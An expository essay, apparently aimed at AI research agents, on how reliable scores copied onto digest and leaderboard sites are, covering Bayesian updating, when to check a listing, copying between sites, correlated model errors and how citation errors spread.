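The relevance check uses only the first 5,000 characters of a page, which for a paper usually means the abstract and part of the introduction. A paper can pass because its abstract is on the right topic, even if the paper doesn't include the experiment described in the claim. On a leaderboard page, those characters might be mostly menus.

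The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Every model's success rate, such as 83.3% or 16.7%, is a multiple of 1/30, and several of these rates are impossible with 130 questions, so each model probably answered 30.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute the drop to information overload.

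That explanation is plausible, but the scoring rules could have produced part of the fall. An agent that has searched more may write longer passages and combine more sources in a sentence, and the rules penalise both. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall also came between 2 and 10 calls, and 10 calls are unlikely to overload a model. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and 79% could be as few as 11 out of 14. With only two models tested, the result is a reason to check citations from long searches more carefully, but it doesn't show that agents should search less.

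In a much larger study, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten models' answers to questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On a five-level scale, 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their sources, ranging from 12% to 45% across models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The two studies' rates aren't comparable because they used different questions, models and rules, but in both, many working links led to pages that didn't support the claim.

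### Can models recognise better sources?

An agent that finds a digest, a leaderboard row and the original paper has to decide which to use. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether five small open models could tell which websites have more authority. They measured authority by PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring sites.

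The models did well when the two sites were far apart in rating. Qwen3-32B chose the right site 99% of the time when given only the names of two sites more than five levels apart on a ten-level scale. When the sites were less than two levels apart, it was right only 37% of the time from names alone, and 73% when it also had text from the pages. Such a model could probably tell a major journal from an obscure blog, but would struggle to choose between two digest sites.

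Yao and colleagues also had the models answer 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. When the models used only the sources they had rated most authoritative, accuracy rose from 51–58% to 63–77%. The researchers had deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sources, so the benefit might be smaller with ordinary search results.

PageRank measures prominence, which can differ from accuracy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a mainstream news aggregator may outrank a respected specialist blog. A popular leaderboard site could likewise outrank a little-known repository containing the original evaluation log, even though the log is better evidence.

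Stronger models seem to choose better sources on general questions. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen-Plus score 3,996 pages from 12 systems on eight measures, using 100 questions about subjects such as shopping and disputed facts. GPT-5's sources had the highest overall score and led on six measures, including site authority and author accountability. However, *SourceBench* is weak evidence on whether agents avoid outdated leaderboards, because Qwen-Plus's scores for how up to date a page was differed from people's by an average of 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

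Choosing a good source and reporting it accurately are separate skills. In Seo and colleagues' data, only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, but 42% misrepresented their source. For a Claude Haiku model, the corresponding figures were 30% and 12%. Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues suggest that a provider's search system may matter more than the model. If so, an agent's chance of encountering a digest depends partly on a search ranking it doesn't control.

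None of these studies measured how often agents rely on digest or leaderboard sites. Seo and colleagues report that 29% of citations went to blogs and social media, 21% to companies and 9% to research, but give no separate figure for digests or leaderboards. They have published their data, so someone could count the citations that link to these sites, though Stack Exchange questions aren't typical of a research agent's work.

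Even that count would miss some of the agents' reliance on these sites. For the language models it tested, SourceBench recorded only the pages cited in the final answer. If an agent learned about a result from a digest and then cited the paper without opening it, the data would show only the paper. Finding such cases would require a log of every search result and page the agent received.

### A correct page that an agent could misread

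An agent can also get a wrong result from a correct page. A plain-text copy of a page from SOTAVerified, the leaderboard site that records reproductions, reads "Showing 15 of 5 papers". The original presumably read "Showing 1–5 of 5 papers", and the conversion lost the dash.

The same copy contains "Code0", because the conversion joined the word "Code" in one column to the number 0 in the next. An agent could easily take this to mean that no code exists.

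Suppose the agent is looking for a baseline for a new sabotage monitor. It might write "no code available" in its notes, then state in its report that the authors never released their code. It might then build its own version from the paper's description. If that version performed badly because of a detail missing from the paper, the agent would underestimate the existing method and overestimate its own improvement.

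The agent tests described above might not catch this error. A judge comparing the note with the stored text would find "Code0" there and could well accept it as support. Only the original page or the repository would show that the agent was wrong.

"Showing 15 of 5 papers" is impossible, so a careful agent has reason to distrust the rest of the text. But if the same conversion turned a gain of "2–3 points" into "23 points", or removed the minus sign from a change of −0.4, the result would look like any other number.

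## How much should one listing change an agent's conclusion?

One listing should change an agent's conclusion a lot if the site rarely gets that kind of claim wrong and the claim was already plausible. An agent should trust a surprising listing much less. Even if a site misreads only 5% of its entries, a third of its apparent records can be false. When an experiment or a safety claim depends on a listing, a two-minute check is nearly always worthwhile.

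### Bayes' rule for a listing

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an agent would give a claim before seeing the listing, and the posterior odds are the odds it should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the listing is if the claim is true than if it is false.

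Suppose an agent thinks a paper is as likely as not to report a score of 62, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Assume the site would list 62 in 85% of cases where the paper reports 62, and in 5% of cases where it reports something else. The likelihood ratio is 85/5, or 17, so the posterior odds are 17 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the agent had started at odds of 1 to 19 because 62 seemed too high, the same listing would raise the odds only to 17 to 19, a probability of 47%.

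If a listing is about equally likely to appear whether or not the paper's claim is true, its likelihood ratio is near 1 and it should barely change the agent's conclusion. For example, an agent learns very little from the word "promising" on a digest site that applies it to almost every method.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google study of how to score websites by the accuracy of their facts, derives the likelihood ratio from a site's accuracy. Suppose a site gives the correct value with probability A and otherwise picks evenly among n wrong values. The ratio is then nA/(1 − A). In the paper's example, A is 0.6 and n is 10, so the ratio is 15. If all eleven values are equally likely beforehand, the prior odds are 1 to 10, and the listing raises the probability that its value is correct from 9% to 60%.

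A yes/no label such as "code available" has only one wrong value, so the same 60% accuracy gives a ratio of just 1.5. A specific number is stronger evidence because a site is unlikely to list that particular number by mistake. But when leaderboard software gets a number wrong, it tends to copy another score from the same paper, such as the one for the development set. If only two wrong numbers are plausible, the ratio falls from 15 to 3.

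All of this concerns what the paper reports. Whether the method really performs that well is a separate claim with its own odds.

### Reliability depends on the kind of claim

A listing on a digest site can be strong evidence that a paper exists but weak evidence for its score. Suppose a site lists 2% of real papers and would list a nonexistent one with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A listing then has a likelihood ratio of 2,000 in favour of the paper's existence. A missing listing has a ratio of about 0.98, so it barely changes the probability that the paper exists. Neither ratio measures whether the site copied the score correctly.

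In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared data from 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-information sites in 2011. The stock sites together gave an average of 1.14 different values for a share's previous closing price and 6.89 for its price-to-earnings ratio. An agent could safely have taken the closing price from almost any of these sites, but not the ratio.

Bloomberg was 83% accurate, while the other four popular financial sites scored 91–94%. Li and colleagues suggest that Bloomberg may define a few measures differently, including earnings per share and the price-to-earnings ratio. They chose the correct answers by a vote among those same five sites, so Bloomberg's figures may have been correct under its own definitions. The figures would still have misled anyone who compared them with another site's, just as two scores labelled "accuracy" can mislead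 an agent if they come from different test procedures.

FlightAware, a flight-tracking site, often gave the wrong scheduled arrival time. When Li and colleagues excluded the site, the average number of different arrival times per flight fell from 1.65 to 1.31. In their one example flight, FlightAware had the wrong arrival time but the right departure time.

A listing's age also affects some claims more than others. StockSmart stopped updating at the start of June 2011, and its accuracy in July was 6%, but it could still have been a good guide to prices on the day it stopped. A leaderboard that stopped updating a year ago may likewise be good evidence for an old score but very poor evidence for the current best one.

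An agent should also separate the site's mistakes from its own. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the software that read web pages made far more errors than the pages themselves contained. If a site copies 95% of scores correctly and an agent reads 95% of the site's entries correctly, the agent gets the paper's score about 90% of the time. If it blames the site for all the errors, it will distrust the site too much and keep misreading other pages.

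### Why surprising entries are wrong more often

Suppose a leaderboard site has 1,000 entries, of which 20 are true records, meaning they beat every earlier score on their benchmark. Assume the site's software misreads 5% of entries and a fifth of those look like records. These numbers are assumptions.

The software reads about 19 of the 20 true records correctly. It misreads 50 entries in all, and 10 of those look like records. The site therefore shows about 29 apparent records, of which 10 (34%) are false. About 40 of the other 971 entries (4%) are wrong.

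The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of a record are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A true record has a 95% chance of appearing as one, and any other entry has a 1% chance (5% × 1/5), so the likelihood ratio is 95. The posterior odds are 95 to 49, or about 2 to 1. The evidence is strong, but true records are so rare that about a third of the apparent ones are still false.

The result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

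| Assumption | True records shown | False records shown | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| Software misreads 1% of entries | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Half of misread entries look like records | 19 | 25 | 57% |
| 200 entries are true records | 190 | 10 | 5% |

The third row is plausible because some common errors, such as mistaking a development score for a test score, tend to push entries towards the top of the leaderboard.

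An agent that sorts a leaderboard and takes the first row is therefore selecting for errors, even if the site's average error rate is low. This is a reason to check surprising entries first, but not to ignore them. In the original example two-thirds of them are real, and a real record may be what the agent is looking for.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent should check a listing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, is greater than the effort of checking.

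L is zero if an error would not affect the agent's work. L is large for decisive claims, those that would change what the agent does next or concludes if they were false.

Suppose an alignment agent is developing a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It looks for a baseline in a table of attack success rates, which measure the share of attacks that get the model to do something it should refuse. The best defence in the table has a rate of 4.8%, the next best has 31%, and the agent's own defence has 20%.

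The listed 4.8% may be 48.0% in the paper. In that case the agent may abandon a defence better than anything in the table, or spend days trying to reproduce a result that nobody achieved. Or 4.8% may be correct but apply only to one weak attack.

The site may also have sorted the table as if higher were better. If the first row shows a defence with a rate of 70% and the agent assumes it is the strongest, the 20% rate of the agent's own defence will look like a huge advance. The agent may then report that its defence is far safer than any alternative, and a developer may rely on that claim even though the true gap to the best alternative is much smaller or doesn't exist.

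The next table applies the rule to a two-minute check. The losses are assumptions. The two error rates come from the example above, one for an average entry and one for an apparent record.

| Use of the entry | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 34% | Check if chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item in a list of related work | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 40% |
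| Baseline for an experiment | 20 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | 0.17% |
| Basis for a safety conclusion | 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 340 hours | 0.003% |

The agent doesn't need a precise error rate to use this rule. At error rates of 1%, 5% and 34%, checking is worthwhile for the experiment and the safety conclusion but not for the list of related work. Hours are a crude measure of the harm from a false safety conclusion, but a higher estimate of that harm would only strengthen the case for checking.

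Because some checks miss errors, p should be the chance that the check finds an error. Comparing the entry with the paper's table takes about two minutes and would reveal the 48.0%. Finding out which attacks the paper used might take half an hour. For a 20-hour experiment, that longer check is worth doing if it has more than a 2.5% chance of finding an error.

At two minutes each, checking 10,000 listings would take 333 hours, so an agent can't check everything. It can check the direction of the ranking, which affects every row, and then the row it is about to use.

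### How models weigh sources without a rule

Research agents already favour some sites over others. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models on shopping, hotel and scholarly searches, comparing results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. In scholarly searches, the models chose arXiv pages 16 to 34 percentage points more often than pages from an average source, and most also favoured alphaXiv. The models were split on Emergent Mind, another site that summarises papers: six favoured it, three avoided it and three showed no clear preference.

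Preferring arXiv to a digest makes sense, since arXiv has the paper itself. A more worrying finding comes from pairs of search results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured source and the better one from a source the model avoided, models that chose just one of the two picked the worse one in 48–70% of scholarly comparisons. When the sources were reversed, they picked the worse one in only 1–9%. The agents saw only titles, excerpts and web addresses, so they might choose better if they could open the pages. The study measured how well results matched a request, not whether the numbers in them were correct.

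Telling a model to ignore the source seems to do little. In a shopping test with five models, Song and colleagues found that telling the models the source had no relation to the price changed the favoured source's share by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap cut that share by 7 to 23 points, and adding the missing price to both items cut it by 3 to 28. If the same holds for research, giving an agent the missing fact, or a specific error rate for a site's scores, would help more than a general warning.

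Models can trust a source more on some subjects than on others. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, most of them small, papers with the same content under different journal names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in 19% when they were about computer vision. They didn't test whether models also trust a source more for some kinds of claim than for others, such as a claim that a paper exists and a claim about its score.

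When sources conflict, a model may also choose an answer it has no good reason to prefer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places. All the models tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. Even when they could reply that the question couldn't be answered, most picked an answer more than half the time. Similarly, an agent that finds two scores for one method may pick the more popular site's number when it should record the score as uncertain.

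### Building reliability into search

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents and a language model answers from them. Ordinary systems choose documents only by how closely they match the question, but researchers have tried to account for source reliability as well.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability by comparing sources with one another:

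1. The system asks the same factual questions of each source separately, and a source with no relevant documents counts as "I don't know".
2. It takes a vote on each question, with equal weight for every source.
3. It scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. It votes again with more weight for the high-scoring sources, and repeats the last two steps until the scores settle.

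The system answers each new question using only a few of the most reliable sources with relevant information. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 give a television series' return date as November 2018, and one with 0.89 gives November 2017. Weighting the votes by reliability gives the correct answer, 2017, whereas a simple majority would give 2018.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on the public claims of two politicians and an account that posts breaking news on X. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, against true rates of 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. The method put the three in the right order but underestimated two by 7 to 8 points. An error of that size would matter more for a very accurate site, because for a yes/no claim, a source that is right 98% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 49, compared with 9 for one that is right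 90% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics have few references to compare and that the estimates need regular updates. Both limits apply to leaderboards. A new benchmark result may appear in only one paper, and other sites that list it may have copied it from one another.

A simpler method is to assign the reliabilities by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.475 and ranks above an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80, which scores 0.24.

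The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten written for the test to be misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but relevance was judged by topic, so this doesn't show that the documents were more accurate. The misleading documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places before the change and 14 after it, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions. On two questions, the number of misleading documents in the top five went up.

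The weights also depend on honest labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that anyone could defeat the system by labelling a false document as peer-reviewed, and they call for an additional signal based on the document's content. Their system would give an accurate AI-written digest the same weight as an inaccurate one.

A single reliability score for a whole site has a similar weakness, because it averages over fields. Suppose a leaderboard site gets the title, link, task, dataset and date right 99% of the time but the reported result only 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 92.5%. An agent that applied this average to the results would expect about 8 errors in every 100, when there would actually be 40. PageRank, the link-based score that Yao and colleagues used, is no safer. Dong and colleagues note that popular gossip sites mostly score high on it.

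One solution is to treat each field of a website as a separate source. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that do this because a site's reliability can differ greatly between fields. Dong and colleagues also split sites by field, but combine fields into broader groups when there is too little data. If a site provides only two birth dates, two birthplaces and two genders, their software uses all six facts together to estimate the site's accuracy.

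Combining fields makes the estimate steadier, but it can hide the problem that the split was meant to reveal. An agent can instead check more entries in the field that matters. If it checks 20 randomly chosen scores and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need to check about 300 scores and find no errors.

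### Three policies for using these sites

An operator could forbid an agent to cite digest and leaderboard sites, let it use them only to find papers, or let it accept their claims but have it reduce the weight it gives them by an amount that depends on the site and the field.

A ban on citing these sites is easy to enforce because a program can search a report for their addresses. It suits final reports and safety claims, where the reader should be able to go straight to the evidence. But an agent can obey the ban by reading a digest and citing a paper it never opened, which makes its reliance on the digest harder to see. The ban works better if the agent must also open a primary source for every decisive claim. It needs an exception for leaderboards whose operators run the tests themselves, since the leaderboard is then the primary source.

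For most research, the best default is to use the sites only to find papers. They do this well, and a false claim in a digest then usually wastes no more than the time it takes to open one paper. The agent still has to confirm that it has found the right document. *Idea2Prior* (2026), which describes a system for finding earlier work related to a research idea, notes that scholarly indexes provide useful metadata and links, but that users must still check a paper's identity across its preprint and published records. If a digest makes an important paper look irrelevant, the agent won't open the paper and discover the error. An agent that plans to claim that nobody has tried something should therefore also search the papers directly.

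Discounting makes sense when an agent needs thousands of claims and no single one is decisive, such as when charting how many papers use a benchmark each year. Random errors may largely cancel out in such a chart, but errors in the same direction won't. A proper discount needs an error rate for each site and field, and few sites publish one. Ritzert's leaderboard for graph learning is an exception, but its 99.2% precision comes from only ten papers. Without such figures, an agent can still use rough discounts to decide which entries to check first.

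A discount is also the only one of the three policies that lets an agent use a listing when the paper is unavailable, perhaps because the authors withdrew it or the publisher charges for access. The agent should first look for another primary source, such as the authors' repository or an evaluation log. If it finds none, it can record that the site lists 4.8% and that it couldn't see the paper, which is enough for a list of related work. For a baseline, the agent can run the defence itself if the code exists, which takes longer but gives a result under its own test conditions.

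When an agent can't check a claim, it has to compare the benefit of using it, B, with the loss if it is wrong, L. Using the claim is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × B > p × L, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong. If relying on the 4.8% figure would save 20 hours and a false safety conclusion would lose 1,000 hours, p must be below 2%. A one-in-three chance that an apparent record is false is far above that limit, so the agent should leave the record out of the safety conclusion.

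## Does agreement between sites add evidence?

Agreement between sites is strong evidence if each site extracted its information from the paper independently, but weak evidence if they share one record. Several leaderboard sites hold the same Papers with Code archive, so an agent that finds a score on three of them may have found three copies of the same data. Sites that process papers separately can also make the same mistake if they use similar models.

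### Three readers of one score

Suppose three sites each misread a score 10% of the time, and two wrong readings match one time in five. If the sites work independently, the chance that all three list the same wrong score is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.00004

or 4 in 100,000. If the second and third sites copied the first, it is 1 in 10, because every mistake on the first site appears on all three.

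Similar models that read the paper separately fall somewhere in between. In the table, each site still has a 10% error rate. The 60% comes from a study of multiple-choice questions, described below. The "half the time" figure is an assumption, since some tables are harder to read than others.

| How the three readings are related | Chance that all three list the same wrong score |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4 in 100,000 |
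| Separate, but wrong readings match the first one 60% of the time | 36 in 100,000 |
| As in the row above, and when the first site is wrong, each of the others is wrong half the time | 900 in 100,000 |
| Two sites copied the first | 10,000 in 100,000 |

An agent rarely knows which row applies, and even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that two sites copied the first and a 90% chance that all three took their scores from the paper independently. If all three list the same score, the chance that the score is wrong is about 1.3%. If the agent could rule out copying, that chance would be about 0.005%. A fourth matching site that may also have copied wouldn't lower the 1.3%, but finding out where the first three got their data might.

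### Sites with the same archive

Finding the same old result on CodeSOTA, Papers With Code 2, SOTAVerified and Wizwand adds almost no evidence beyond finding it on one of them, because all four drew on the Papers with Code data. CodeSOTA names that data as the source of more than 1,500 historical results. Papers With Code 2's *Browse State-of-the-Art*, which lists 40,176 benchmarks, also credits the archive. SOTAVerified and Wizwand started from the same data.

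The sites describe the archive so differently that an agent might not realise it is the same one. CodeSOTA's *The Data Flywheel* counts 79,817 papers in it, while SOTAVerified's founder, uberdavid, counts 658,000. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, a public copy, has about 300,000 links between papers and code, compared with SOTAVerified's 257,000. The totals may differ because the sites used different snapshots or counting methods, so the differences don't show that the sites collected their data separately.

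Papers with Code also copied from others. Its software *sota extractor* took tables from six sources, including NLP-progress, a hand-compiled list of the best results in language processing, and the official leaderboard of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. If Papers with Code and NLP-progress agree on an old result, both may therefore be showing the same record. In the software's data format, a task can include an optional link to the table's original source. The row for an individual score has only links to the paper, code and model, so a site that imported just the rows would not show who took each score from the paper.

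Developers have trained some extraction software on these records or tested it against them. Kardas and colleagues took AxCell's larger test set from Papers with Code, and SciREX, another dataset for developing such software, draws on 1,170 articles from the site. If a record is wrong, software trained on it may learn the mistake, and a test that uses the record as its answer key will count the same mistake as correct.

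The revived Papers with Code may be more independent. Niels Rogge writes that the site is adding results gradually, starting with models that Hugging Face's Transformers library supports, and doesn't mention importing the archive. If its software extracts results directly from each paper, a match with one of the archive sites means that two independent extractions agree.

An agent that works only from search results may never see the line that credits the archive. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet, and the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 18 of its reports without opening a page.

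### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

An agent can sometimes detect copying even when a site doesn't name its source. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Independent sites will seldom choose the same wrong answer, so shared errors suggest copying. Shared right answers are weaker evidence of copying because two accurate sites will agree on most of them anyway.

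Their method compares how likely each kind of agreement is with and without copying. Let ε be the error rate, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of a copier's values that it takes from the other site. Two independent sites list the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. The table uses an error rate of 10%, five possible wrong values and a copier that copies 80% of its values.

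| What two sites list for one entry | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 81% | 88.2% | multiplied by 1.09 |
| The same wrong value | 0.2% | 8.04% | multiplied by 40 |
| Different values | 18.8% | 3.76% | divided by 5 |

If an agent initially thinks there is a 20% chance of copying between two sites, finding that they share 20 correct values raises that probability to 58%. If two of the 20 shared values are wrong, the probability rises above 99.9%.

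This method requires the agent to know which values are wrong, which is often what it is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues' software therefore starts by guessing the true values by a vote. It then estimates which sites copied from which, gives copied votes less weight and votes again, repeating these steps until the answers stop changing. A copier still gets a fraction of a vote, because it may have supplied or checked some values itself. If c is 80%, that fraction is 0.2, so three matching sites count as 1.4 votes if two of them copied the first.

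Dong and colleagues tried this on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote got 71% of the lists right, compared with 79% after allowing for each store's accuracy, 83% after allowing for copying, and 87% after allowing for both. Of 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, the software flagged 508 as likely cases of copying. A vote among just the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got only 58% of the lists right.

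Copying is harder to detect on leaderboards because programs are much more likely to report some wrong values than others. Two programs can both mistake a paper's development score for its test score without either copying the other, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying when it is an unusual one. In the extreme case where independent programs that both misread a score always report the same wrong value, a shared mistake multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only about 8.

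HyperAI and Papers With Code 2 almost certainly hold the same record for TDMS-IE, an early extraction system, so their agreement on a micro F1 of 7.5 counts as only one piece of evidence. HyperAI doesn't name a source for its leaderboard, but both sites swap TDMS-IE's precision and recall. Software that confused the two columns should have swapped them for AxCell as well, but HyperAI lists AxCell's figures in the right order. HyperAI's *Scientific Results Extraction*, the page that leads to the leaderboard, also calls the benchmark "nlp-tdms-exp-arxiv-only", which is Papers With Code 2's name for it in a different format.

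HyperAI included the condition "arxiv-only" on its task page but dropped it from the leaderboard's heading.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to the multiple-choice questions behind two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

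Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did models that were more accurate. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than the average, would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. Two of the best models from rival companies are therefore less independent than they seem. Company names can also be a poor guide to independence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

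These percentages cover only questions that both models missed, so they don't show how often models miss the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. Across the 160, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, which is what random guessing would give, to 100%. Where all 37 chose the same answer, the answer key may be wrong.

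Neither study tested models on copying scores from papers, which is easier and can go wrong in different ways. The closest evidence is Ritzert's comparison of six models, three of which skipped the same nine rows of results. An agent that took the three models' agreement as confirmation would have concluded that those results didn't exist.

Shared mistakes also weaken checks in which one model marks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. A digest site that has one model check another's summaries could overestimate their accuracy in the same way.

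### Do agents prefer what they see first or most often?

Research agents seem to use early and repeated evidence more than they should. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built DeepHalluBench from 100 questions that tend to make agents invent or misuse information, and tested six agents on it, including those from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The agents used far fewer passages from their later searches than from their earlier ones. They also tended to neglect more of the important material later on, even when the pages they found had become more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the anchor effect.

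To test whether repetition mattered, Zhan and colleagues sorted the passages each agent had found into groups with similar content. Among the quarter of groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. All six agents ignored small groups more often, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer evidence that many passages repeat.

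The scoring rule could explain some, perhaps all, of that difference. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group would do better even if the agent picked passages at random. Comparing groups of similar relevance doesn't remove this advantage. The risk from copied scores is much the same whether or not the scoring rule explains the difference. If nine pages repeat a wrong number and one page has the right number, the agent has nine chances to pick up the wrong one.

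Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of the agents' planned steps rested on something they had earlier made up or misreported. This is only partly reassuring, because Zhan and colleagues checked claims against the pages the agents had found, so a score copied accurately from a wrong leaderboard wouldn't have counted as an error.

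### Errors that outlive their corrections

Correcting a page can take weeks, even for the author of the paper it describes. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) describes what happened to Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student who had studied radioactive particles left by British atomic tests off Western Australia. In March 2025, Williams-Hoffman found that AI-written questions and answers had been added to the journal's web page for the paper. The AI had written that the study rested on three measurements instead of 51, apparently confusing it with earlier research that the paper cited.

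Williams-Hoffman needed several weeks and many messages to get the number changed. The publisher, Elsevier, later deleted the whole section. It told Times Higher Education that it had labelled the answers as AI-generated and linked to their sources. An agent that had already saved "three measurements" in its notes would have missed both the correction and the deletion.

Copies of an error make it harder to remove because they look like support for it. In 2009 somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the BBC article counted as evidence for 1991 because the BBC is usually reliable. The correct year returned for good only after a television station reported on the mix-up in 2019. This is called circular sourcing, in which a source copies a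 claim and is then cited as evidence for it.

Errors can also persist across leaderboard sites because, as CodeSOTA notes, the public snapshot of the Papers with Code data no longer gets updates. If one successor site corrects an entry, the snapshot keeps the old value, and so will any new site that starts from it.

Scientists can produce the same effect without software. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them, of which 636 supported it and 21 were critical.

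The underlying evidence was much more evenly divided. Four papers, all from one laboratory, had data supporting the claim, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers. Nobody had refuted the other six, but later authors mostly didn't cite them. Review articles did much to spread the claim, and 63% of all the citation chains passed through a single review that had no data of its own.

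Some statements also became firmer when later papers cited them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. In Greenberg's study, counting citations gave 636 to 21, while counting the papers with data gave 4 to 6. Greenberg studied only one claim and didn't choose it at random, so the study can't show how common such distortion is.

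Numbers can spread in this way too. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It looked for citation chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the figure or doesn't contain it.

Even a formal retraction may not reach readers. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* examines a 2012 *Nature* paper about cell death that was retracted in February 2014 after other groups failed to reproduce its findings. In September 2015 the last author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. Two later papers by other researchers suggested that the original result might be right, so an agent should treat a correction as new evidence, not as the final answer.

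### A misread score passed from agent to agent

Nobody seems to have documented a case of a misread score being copied from a leaderboard into a second agent's work. The example below is invented, but most of its steps resemble documented ones. A leaderboard site lists the attack success rate against a jailbreak defence as 4.8%, but the paper reports 48.0%. A second site then imports the entry.

1. A research agent looking for a baseline finds 4.8% on both sites. It writes "4.8%, two sources agree" in its notes and leaves out the sites' names.
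2. Its report states that the defence cuts the attack success rate to 4.8%, and cites the paper, which the agent never opened.
3. A reader notices the mistake, and the first site changes its entry to 48.0%. The second site and the report still have 4.8%.
4. A later agent finds the report and both sites. Two documents list 4.8% and one lists 48.0%, so the agent takes the corrected entry for the mistake.
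5. The later agent publishes a paper with 4.8% in its table of baselines. Leaderboard software reads the table correctly and creates a new entry from it.

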